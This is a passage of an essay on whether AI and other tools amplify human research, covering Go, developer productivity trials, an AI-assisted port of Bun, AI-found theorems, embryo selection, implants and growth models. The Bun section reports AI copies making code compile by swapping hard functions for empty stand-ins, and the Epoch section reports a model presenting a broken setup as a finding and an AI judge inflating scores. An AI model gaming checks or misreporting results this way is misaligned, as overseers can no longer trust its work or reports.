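Strong programs have made people better at playing without them, at least in the board game Go. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a strong program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Move quality had barely changed for decades, but it rose after programs began beating the best humans in 2016. Players also tried more new moves, and these were better than earlier new moves. Some of the gain probably comes from memorised openings. But the players had no computer during their games, so their own skill had improved, which is what matters for the burden of knowledge. Go players have an unusual advantage in learning from a machine, because a program can rate any move within seconds.

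### When a team beats its better member

Chess programs overtook people gradually, and a similar pattern appears across other tasks. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

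Teams of people and AI did 0.46 SD better than people alone when people were stronger than the AI, and 0.54 SD worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. In one experiment, on identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent. The people knew enough to tell when the AI had made a mistake. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. People overruled the AI too often when it was right.

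Most of these experiments involved choosing between fixed options. The teams did better on tasks where people created something, such as a piece of writing, but these tasks made up only about a tenth of the results, and the gain could have been due to chance. The AI systems were also much weaker than today's. If the pattern holds, though, adding a person will make the result worse on more tasks as AI improves.

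People working with an AI assistant usually do better than they would alone, which is the comparison that matters when deciding whether to use one. Whether IA could sustain acceleration depends more on whether the team also outperforms the AI alone, because a person who adds nothing to the team no longer contributes to the improvement.

### Software developers

People have used AI assistants most heavily in programming, and the best early trial there found that AI slowed experienced developers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which was run by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. METR paid 16 developers to work through 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The tasks took 19 per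 cent longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

These developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code and strict standards. An assistant has less to offer someone who already knows the code well. Becker and colleagues limited their result to that setting and the tools of early 2025, both of which have since changed.

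METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with 57 developers recruited from August 2025, including ten from the original group. Tasks took the returning developers 18 per cent less time with AI and the new ones 4 per cent less, but neither estimate was certain enough to rule out no effect. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helped most, and METR considers its figures a likely lower bound on the time saved.

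A newer pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. It randomly assigned people to Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to speed up a script for training AI models. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, 1.8 times as fast. The better assistant clearly made these people more productive, but the pilot covered a single task with an easily timed result, and it does not show how much of the gain would have remained if the AI had worked without them.

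Writing code is also only part of making software. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes research at MIT and the Wharton School on more than 100,000 developers. Those using AI agents that edit code alongside them wrote 741 per cent more lines and submitted 65 per cent more batches of changes for review, but released only 20 per cent more software. On these figures, they wrote about seven times as much code per release. Some of that code may be padding, and the researchers attributed the rest of the gap to "human bottlenecks", such as reviewing and testing. Releasing 20 per cent more software is still a substantial gain, and it is the one that users notice.

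### One engineer and 64 copies of Claude

Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript software Bun, got much further by arranging the work so that he did not have to review most of the code himself. He had written the first version largely alone in a year, in the programming language Zig. In May 2026 he had Claude translate it into Rust, a language that rules out many of the memory errors behind Bun's crashes. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), translating the 535,496 lines took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. If so, he accomplished nearly 70 times as much per day as each of them would have. The comparison relies on his own estimate, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

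He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the old code should look in the new code, and Claude wrote this up as a guide. He then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. After that, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, two others saw only the changes and had instructions to find problems in them, and a fourth made the corrections.

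When something went wrong, Sumner changed the instructions and let the copies redo the work. Early on, the copies were undoing one another's changes because they shared the same files, so he banned the commands responsible. Later he asked for code that would compile, and some copies got it to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. The programmer Willison (2026) called the effort "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

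The final change added just over a million lines. At one line a second, reading it would have taken 280 hours, or seven working weeks. Sumner read a good deal of the code side by side with the original, but he relied mainly on Bun's own tests, which make more than a million checks. The tests were written in a third language, so they worked on the new version unchanged. He merged the new code only after every test passed on every type of computer that Bun supports.

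Nineteen known faults still got through and have since been fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a line that checked a result also performed a necessary step. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust leaves its equivalent out of the version that users receive, so the step was missing there even though the developers' test version worked. A reader who knew both languages might have caught this, but not one who knew neither.

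Sumner also protected his team's understanding by asking for a close translation. This was less elegant than a fresh design, but anybody who knew the old code could follow the new. The team's understanding kept up with the output mainly because they had most of that understanding before the translation. They would not have had it for a new program of a million lines.

His skill as a supervisor came from work he had done by hand. Years earlier he had translated another program from one programming language to another without AI, and that experience persuaded him to convert Bun all at once. Few projects have anyone who knows them so well, or a million checks ready to run. The port is strong evidence that AI can multiply what an expert does when a test can show whether the result is right, but it is much weaker evidence about work without such a test.

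### Can consulting AI replace learning a second field?

Sumner already knew his subject, but many researchers need knowledge from a field they have never studied. An AI system that can draw on both fields could help them in place of a colleague they would otherwise have to find. It could also spot connections that Swanson's searches missed because two fields used different words for the same thing.

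In his work on AI in research and development, Jones treats a research project as a set of tasks, some of which AI can take over. Whether this reduces how much researchers must learn depends on what they need to know for the remaining tasks. If AI runs a statistical analysis but the researcher still has to decide whether the method suits her data, she saves time on calculation, though she may still need a statistics course.

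Andy Matuschak, who designs tools for learning, distinguishes knowledge that better AI may make unnecessary from knowledge people will still need. In *What kinds of learning will be valuable*, he writes that he needed to know two programming languages to catch an AI's mistakes in translating between them. He thinks that need may be temporary, because a right answer exists and a better model would find it. Designing software or planning a city is different, because people often discover what they want only while doing the work. To direct an AI in such work, they need the vocabulary to describe what they want and the taste to recognise it.

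By this reasoning, consulting AI can replace a second field's techniques sooner than its judgement. The research institute Epoch AI found an example when it tried AI on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who had run such experiments would have suspected the setup at once, but a newcomer to the field would probably have published the finding.

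If the newcomer asks another AI to check the work, its judgement may be too generous. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with a professional's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 16.1 per cent of projects in mid-2026, up from 2.5 per cent less than eight months before. When the researchers replaced the human judges with an AI, it put GPT-5.5's score at almost three times the true figure. On an architecture job, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but its 3D model was flawed, and a judge had to open the 3D model to notice.

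AI reviewers did better on Bun, where they caught real bugs and a set of tests also checked the code. So a researcher can rely on AI in an unfamiliar field most safely when she can check its answers with something other than AI. Mathematics with computer-checked proofs is the clearest case, and parts of engineering come close. In medicine and economics, mistakes often take years to show up.

Scientists who use AI already do better individually. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics, and papers building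 on it engaged 22 per cent less with one another.

Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws people towards problems that already have plenty of data. James Evans, a co-author, had earlier found something similar in online journals, and the same objection applies here. Scientists were not randomly assigned to use AI, so ambitious people in popular fields may have taken it up first. Most of the papers in the study also used earlier kinds of machine learning, which classify images or predict structures but do not explain an unfamiliar subject. The study is therefore a weak guide to what a good assistant does for someone crossing between fields. It does show that a tool can speed up each scientist while the group explores slightly less, and the burden argument depends on the group's progress.

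### Theorems that people study afterwards

In July 2026 people used AI to settle a problem in algebra that had been open since 1939, and only then tried to understand the answer. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take several numbers and produce several others using only addition and multiplication. It held that if such a map can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that it was false (Monash Lens, *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*). *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had prompted the question and that Claude Fable did work that led to the counterexample. The paper also confirms the result in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs.

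The counterexample is a map that turns three numbers into three others. The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output doesn't determine the input. Checking this takes a few minutes of school arithmetic, and a short calculation shows that the map can be undone near every point.

The next day the mathematician Terence Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog. He wrote that the example was very quick to check but looked like a "massive miracle". For it to work, 1,329 quantities had to cancel out, while each of the map's three formulas had at most 120 coefficients to adjust. He thought it highly unlikely that anyone would find it by brute force.

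Tao's explanation starts with multiplication. The product (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) can be written as a linear factor times a quadratic one in three ways, depending on which root belongs to the linear factor. A map that multiplies the two factors therefore sends three inputs to the same output. Once Tao fixes the scale of the factors, the map can still be undone locally. If the linear factor has the root 1 and both factors change very slightly, the product's root near 1 must still belong to the linear factor.

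This map has too many dimensions, so the last step is to take a three-dimensional slice of it. For one kind of slice, the set of inputs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and the result is the counterexample. Tao confirmed this by calculation but had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen tried a different approach in *Jacobian Conjecture* and could explain which combinations of variables appear in the formulas, but not the numbers in front of them.

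Mathematicians understood most of the example within a day or so, with some help from AI. Tao used a chatbot to discuss the problem and check his calculations. The explanation is more useful than the formula for further work, because it shows why three inputs give the same output and suggests what else to try. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions. But mathematicians may have understood the example so quickly largely because the formula fits on three lines.

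The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers, is a harder test. Claude and Alpöge proved it in November 2026. *AI #196*, an issue of thezvi's weekly blog digest of AI news, reports that the proof first ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. At one line a minute, a mathematician would need about 145 working years to absorb the first version and less than eight months to absorb the second. Mathematicians don't read proofs this way, and would look first for an outline of the main ideas, but the shorter version is something one person could study.

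An AI that shortens a proof is doing the job of the editors in Scott Alexander's story, who were scarcest for the newest material. AI eases that shortage because it can work on a proof that nobody yet understands. But a shorter proof is not necessarily clearer, and proofs may arrive faster than anyone can understand them. Each new theorem also adds to what the next student could usefully know. Whether the burden of knowledge grows or shrinks therefore depends on whether AI is better at producing results or at explaining them, and in 2026 it is clearly producing them very fast.

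Theoretical computer scientists have started to treat the gap as a practical problem. STOC, one of their leading conferences, adopted experimental rules for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, its programme committee said that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The conference's public list had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two editions.

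A video is a modest test, since an author can rehearse an explanation that AI wrote. But it takes little effort, and an author who cannot explain a proof even with AI's help is unlikely to build on it. The committee was worried about reviewers' time and about what readers can now infer about an author from a paper. It had less need to worry about whether the theorems were true, since proof checkers can increasingly settle that.

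### Directors, and the slow step

AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that it failed to do an ordinary researcher's job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, and none met the standard for employees on any task. Graded by hand, Fable 5.2 reached about 82 per cent of that standard on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

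Because a proof is either right or wrong, a machine can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes a check. No such check exists for whether a research plan is worth a month of somebody's time, and Epoch's tasks mostly need that kind of judgement. In the earlier round, models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. When Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's style and asked for a graphic to match, it produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer drew a simple one.

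A score of 82 per cent is also less helpful than it sounds, because a person has to find and fix the other 18 per cent. On the other hand, the standard changes for people but not for the models. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and its staff now partly automate that step. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, the writer Ethan Mollick says he thinks the model is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but still well behind in some areas. He found those areas harder to describe than before, since they no longer came down to simple errors. This also makes the model harder to supervise, because people can guard against a weakness more easily when they can describe it.

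A hopeful reading of all this is that people become directors. Mathew prompted a question and Sumner chose a method, and each helped produce something that one person working alone had little chance of doing in the time. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would need no more than 20 minutes of his attention a month. It screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter on upcoming public building projects and read the agendas of 201 local governments for the first issues, though it is unclear whether anyone will pay for it. These cases fit Ashby's idea that a small human selection can lead to a much larger one.

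The less hopeful reading is that people are becoming the slowest step. Developers produce several times as much code but release only a fifth more software, and mathematicians study a proof after a machine has finished it. Chess players once directed their programs but came to hinder them. On this view, each improvement in AI increases the share of time taken up by the remaining human work, until someone removes that work from the process.

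The evidence from AI companies leans towards the second reading, at least within AI research. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This is acceleration in the strict sense, because the rate of progress itself rose. METR thought AI's own work was probably responsible for most of the increase. The estimate is a partial answer to Hanson, who asked in 1998 whether anybody had figures showing that more minds made technology improve faster.

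The estimate is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. The estimate also doesn't distinguish between people achieving more with AI and AI achieving more with fewer people. The work is still a partnership, because Anthropic's staff choose the aims and much else, but the rapid improvement was in the software.

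Both readings apply to the same people. Sumner directed his system and was also its slowest part, so he put a lot of effort into tests and instructions that could work without him. AI extended what he could do as far as those checks allowed. Where no such checks exist, as with Epoch's research plans, people have to rely on their own knowledge, and AI extends what they can do only as fast as they can judge its output.

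This makes the supply of good judges important, and their training may suffer first. Sumner knew what to ask for because he had once written Bun by hand. In his note, Matuschak wonders how much people need to make things themselves to develop taste. If they need to do a lot of it, a student who has only supervised AI will be worse at supervising it, and would first need to spend some years doing the work by hand. A field that skips those years would save time now but, about a generation later, have too few people who can direct AI.

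## Are the gains too slow or too scattered to matter?

If people need years of work by hand before they can judge what AI produces, amplification can still go only as fast as people can be trained. Sceptics therefore object that a round of improvement takes too long when it depends on people. They also object that tools speed up a few steps of research and leave the others as slow as before, so research as a whole hardly gets faster.

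### How long one round takes

A round starts when somebody makes a better tool or method, and ends when people who benefited from it make the next one. The table gives rough lengths for five kinds of round. The last column shows how much each round must improve people's abilities to match a steady gain of 2 per cent a year.

| What improves | Length of a round | Rounds in 30 years | Gain needed per round |
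|---|---|---|---|
| A software tool | 3 months | 120 | 0.5% |
| An AI model | 6 months | 60 | 1% |
| The training of a researcher | 10 years | 3 | 22% |
| A school system | 15 years | 2 | 35% |
| A human generation | 25 years | About 1 | 64% |

The ten years run from a student's first degree to her first independent research, and the fifteen from the design of a new curriculum until its first pupils leave school. Few reforms have produced a gain close to 35 per cent across a whole school system, and even good ones spread slowly, as the century-long neglect of spaced practice shows.

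Improvement doesn't have to be slow just because each round is long, though. If each year's pupils use slightly better textbooks than the last year's, each year's school-leavers will know slightly more, so the twelve years of schooling delay the gains but don't reduce them. Publishers can revise a chapter without waiting twelve years, because a test a month after the lesson will show which explanation worked.

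Delay does more damage to acceleration, because acceleration requires each gain to help produce the next. Suppose each round raises the ability to make the next improvement by 10 per cent. That ability grows by about 0.6 per cent a year if rounds take 15 years, and by 21 per cent if they take six months. Rounds are slow when better-taught pupils must grow up before they can improve teaching. They are faster in software, where METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that progress has already sped up. Engineers there gain speed partly by removing people from the process.

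### Selecting embryos

Changing people's brains could make each round larger. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom published an analysis of embryo selection, in which a couple having fertility treatment tests several embryos and implants the one whose genes predict the highest intelligence. In the abstract, reprinted in *New Paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they forecast "significant" but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

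They assumed that the genetic potential of a couple's embryos varies with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten random embryos averages about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 11.5 points, which is the gain the blog Interweave Consulting (2016) reported from their table. The gain rises slowly with more embryos. By the same arithmetic, the best of a hundred would average 18.8 points above the mean.

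These figures assume that the clinic can predict an embryo's genetic potential perfectly. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, by the independent researcher Gwern, put the upper limit at nine points for the best of ten embryos, using the common genetic variants that researchers could measure in 2016 and 2017. That limit assumes a predictor that explains a third of the variation in intelligence. One that explained a tenth would give about five points.

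Even a modest average gain would greatly increase the number of people with very high scores. If every child gained 11.5 points, roughly nine times as many people would have an IQ above 145. But if only one birth in ten involved selection, the number would not quite double. A rise in average scores also has a precedent, though an imperfect one. Scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, according to *SRG 4*, notes from an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. That is 7.5 points in 25 years, and growth did not accelerate. Some of that rise may reflect familiarity with the kind of puzzle that tests contain.

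Repeating the selection in a laboratory could produce much larger gains. In iterated embryo selection, technicians would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine them and select again, without waiting for anyone to grow up. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* puts the possible gain at several standard deviations and identifies making eggs and sperm from stem cells as the main technical obstacle. Mother Jones (2026) reported that every developed country bans or tightly restricts editing embryos directly.

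However many rounds of selection a laboratory completes, the result is still a baby, and a commenter on the essay *New cause area human intelligence amplification* estimated that an enhanced child would need 20 to 25 years to be able to work as a researcher. The burden of knowledge would still apply after that. One member of the reading group applied Good's argument to people, imagining an "ultraintelligent person" who could produce even better people. Another replied that somebody three standard deviations above von Neumann would still lack the time and memory to become an expert in every field. Learning faster would help such a person a great deal, but they would start with no knowledge, like everybody else.

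### Brain implants in 2026

Surgeons can put implants into adults, so there is no need to wait for a child to grow up. So far, implants mostly restore abilities that other people already have. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports that 21 people had an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, in late January 2026. By the company's figures, several of them controlled a cursor at 8 to 10 bits per second, about the rate of an able-bodied person with a mouse. Vinge thought in 1993 that even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients, and paralysed people already find about a tenth of that useful.

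Speech implants do better. *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026) describes Casey Harrell, who has the motor neurone disease ALS and has used an implant to communicate more than 1.9 million words over nearly two years. He averages about 56 words a minute, and another system has reached 78, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation.

The hardware is improving slowly. Synchron, a rival of Neuralink, threads its device into a blood vessel in the brain to avoid open surgery. In November 2026 it confirmed that it had paused trials of its second version because of a problem with the signal cable (Infobae, *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral*, 2026). The company said the pause had nothing to do with safety. Researchers also have trouble comparing the safety of different implants. Tu's *Clinical safety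 assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (2026) attributes this to small and sometimes overlapping groups of patients, incomplete long-term follow-up and inconsistent ways of counting exposure.

A software tool can reach more people in an afternoon than Neuralink's implants might reach in a year. Musk has promised "high-volume" production, which the head of a competing company took to mean hundreds of implants a year, moving towards the low thousands, according to The Debrief's *Neuralink reaches 21 patients as Elon Musk continues push*.

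A faster connection to a computer may not help a healthy person much. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that implants carry serious health risks and must improve on eyes and fingers that already work well, and that the brain is probably the slow part. The optic nerve can carry something like a million bits per second, by Vinge's figure, but people read a difficult page slowly because they have to understand it. Bostrom also doubted that one brain could download knowledge from another, since each brain stores concepts in its own way. If he is right, implants cannot spare people the years of study that make up the burden of knowledge.

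### Smarter people as an alternative to AI

*A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* sets out his ranking of five routes to superintelligence. He thought AI and whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain into software, could lead to full superintelligence. Biological enhancement might produce a weak form by itself, and brain implants were unlikely to produce any. Better networks and organisations could help with the first two routes.

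He still wanted people to improve themselves first. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he wrote that enhancement would not let people keep up with machines, whose ultimate limits are far higher. It would even bring machine superintelligence sooner, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He thought this was probably worth it if a more competent humanity oversaw the transition.

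Others now see enhancement as a partial substitute for AI. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the problem of making a superhuman AI want what people want as solvable in principle but far beyond today's researchers. It suggests that people "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might solve it, and that others could usually follow their reasoning and judge their character. It adds that faster progress in medicine and science would weaken the excuse for rushing to build such an AI. In 1998 Yudkowsky dismissed enhancement as too slow to bring about a singularity, but slowness is less of a drawback for someone who wants to postpone one.

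Time is still the main difficulty. The essay *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* makes the case for genetic enhancement and concedes that it would be almost useless if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived within 15 years. Its reply is a calculation. Suppose AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, and that enhanced people could make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50. The chance that AGI first arrives during those ten years is

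0.95^40 − 0.95^50 = 0.13 − 0.08 = 0.05

so bringing the date forward would remove five percentage points of risk. A 10 per cent yearly chance would cut the benefit to about one point.

Reducing a risk this large by five points would matter a great deal. But on the same assumptions, AGI has an 87 per cent chance of arriving before year 40, when the enhanced people would be ready. The plan therefore works mainly if governments hold AI back for decades, and the essay recommends a pause. The essay doubts that AGI is close, partly because it holds that AI systems mostly copy what people have already shown them. That view is harder to maintain after the theorems of 2026.

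The essay's most useful point is that improving adults might take decades too, even though methods for them seem faster. A scientist who alters an adult's brain may have to wait a year to see the effect and then has one data point, while geneticists can learn from billions of people who already exist. Each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes in an implant could also take years of work.

### When tools speed up only part of the work

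The complaint about scattered gains comes with an exact calculation. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and new tools make 30 per cent of the work ten times faster. Those 30 days shrink to 3, the other 70 stay as they were, and the project takes 73 days. The work as a whole goes 100/73, or 1.37, times faster. If the tools did their part instantly, it would still take 70 days, so the gain can never exceed 1.43. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If p is the share of the work that speeds up, and m is how many times faster it becomes, then

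overall speed = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/m]

| Share of the work that speeds up | Overall speed if it goes ten times faster | Overall speed if it becomes instant |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Once a tool has made one part of the work much faster, improving it further saves little time. Making the same 30 per cent of the work a hundred times faster saves less than three more days, whereas a tool that only doubled the speed of another 30 per cent would save 15.

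Scattered gains can therefore add up. Ten tools that each halved a different tenth of the work would halve the whole, though each would save only 5% on its own. The overall gain is disappointing when tools improve only a few steps. AI assistants, for example, helped developers write seven times as much code but release only a fifth more software. In research, the neglected steps are often the ones that depend on a person's understanding, such as judging whether a result makes sense.

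The calculation also assumes that every project needs the same steps in the same proportions, but researchers can rearrange their work when one step takes less time and effort. Engineers who once built many physical models of a wing now simulate most designs and build a few, and Sumner ran a million automatic checks instead of reading a million lines of code. How far this can go depends on how well more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when extra work of one kind cannot make up for any loss of the other.

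### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, built a model of economic growth on the same idea. This is Charles Jones of Stanford, not the Benjamin Jones who named the burden of knowledge. With σ below 1, every task is a "weak link", because an infinite amount of one cannot replace another. If machines did tasks that account for a share s of the economy at no cost, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

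[1 / (1 − s)]^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2 per cent richer if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5. Even if machines did half of all paid work, about a third of the economy, with infinite productivity, output would rise by only 18 per cent with σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer.

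The 18 per cent is low partly because the calculation leaves the output of every other task unchanged. If the people who had done the automated work moved to the remaining tasks and were just as good at them, the same assumptions would give a gain of nearly 80 per cent. That would be a very large one-time gain, but not an explosion.

The full model lets the economy adjust and lets automation speed up research too. In this model, most past growth came from shifting tasks from people to machines, which improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, later productivity growth would have been 87 per cent lower. Automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, so growth accelerates, but it reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if the historical pattern continues. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer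 industry, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

The history behind these forecasts is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti had no direct record of which tasks businesses had automated, so they used estimates from ChatGPT. When they halved these estimates, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improved in private business fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The forecasts also depend on when automation happens. Bayesian Investor thinks it will come sooner than Jones will consider, and so expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040 (*Weak links and limits to economic growth*, 2026). *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the dispute largely to disagreement over whether production bottlenecks seriously limit growth.

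In Jones and Tonetti's model, the most important number for intelligence amplification is how fast people get better at their own tasks. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.5 per cent a year, largely by assumption. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, machines eventually do everything else in abundance, and growth settles at that 0.5 per cent. Better teaching and better tools for thinking are attempts to raise this rate. If people improved by 2 per cent a year on the tasks only they can do, growth would settle at 2 per cent. Growth would keep accelerating only if people's rate of improvement kept rising.

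In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones writes that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one. By his account, growth speeds up a great deal only after machines have taken over nearly all the weak links. If people stay part of the thinking system, some of those links remain by definition, so IA has to strengthen them.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

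The sceptics' best evidence comes from the whole economy. In their 2020 paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb divided the growth rate of technology or productivity by the number of researchers needed to produce it. They estimated that number from research spending, adjusted for skilled workers' wages.

Computer chips are their clearest case. The density of chips kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity had halved about every 13 years, so research effort had to double that often to keep growth constant. Jones and Tonetti's model takes its figures for research from this work. With those figures, keeping the stock of ideas growing at the same rate takes eight times as much research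 each time the stock doubles.

Chip designers used each generation of computers to design the next, so if better tools were enough for acceleration, it should have appeared first in chip design.

Later work has partly supported the finding. Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund found falling research productivity among firms in China and Germany. But Teresa Fort and colleagues, in a 2025 study of American firms over 46 years, found that patents per researcher had risen, with little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents. The link between patents and growth was fairly stable, but the part of firms' growth unrelated to patents had weakened. If they are right, some of the apparent fall in research productivity comes from elsewhere in the economy. Patents are a loose measure of ideas, though, and firms can file more of them without having better ideas.

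The measure also makes the decline look steeper. It counts percentage growth, so a researcher who adds the same absolute amount to an economy twice as large appears half as productive. Percentage growth is the right standard for judging whether research contributes steadily to growth, but a decline by that standard does not mean that researchers achieve less than their predecessors did.

The effect of computers has been similarly hard to find in productivity figures, and they seem to have raised growth for only about a decade. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour grew by about 1.5 per cent a year from 1973 to 1995, then by about 3 per cent a year over the following decade, when businesses took up computers and the internet on a large scale. Growth fell back to about 1.5 per cent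 a year for most of the next fifteen years, while smartphones, search engines and online libraries spread to nearly everyone.

### Would it have been worse without the tools?

Defenders of amplification can answer that research productivity would have fallen faster without computers. If tools for thinking raised productivity by 1 per cent a year and it still fell by 5 per cent a year, it would have fallen by about 6 per cent a year without them. Their answer must be at least partly right for chips, because nobody could lay out billions of transistors by hand.

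On its own, this answer is too convenient, since it would fit any decline. It becomes a real argument only when researchers can compare people who had a tool with similar people who did not. The studies of patent libraries and BITNET made such comparisons and found real gains. According to the preferred estimates, the libraries raised local patenting by 18 per cent. If the whole country's research had improved by that much, it would have offset about three years of the decline that Bloom and colleagues measured. Offsetting the decline permanently would require an improvement of this size every three years.

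Another reply is that the benefits are real but delayed. The economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric motors. Power stations were selling electricity in the early 1880s, but American factories saw large productivity gains only in the 1920s. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and laid out the building around the flow of work. Research may have to change in a similar way before AI has its full effect.

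People take time to reorganise their work around new tools, which is a good reason not to judge AI by the productivity figures of 2026. But that time is part of each round of improvement, so the delay does little to support the claim of acceleration. If the delay is forty years, then the gains are too slow, even if they are not too scattered. The tools could sustain acceleration only if the people who build them adopt them long before everyone else does, as Engelbart planned with his programmers. AI companies now do this, which is why their research may be speeding up while the economy's growth looks ordinary.

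### Hanson's condition for explosive growth

A few months before his debate with Vinge, Hanson (1998) worked out in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* what a technology would need to do to make the whole economy grow explosively. He starts with investment, which people make only if the promised return is worth the wait. If they discount the future by 3 per cent a year and their consumption is growing by g per cent a year, they want a return of about 3 + g per cent, or 5 per cent when g is 2. The required return rises with g because people who expect to be richer later need a better reason to save now.

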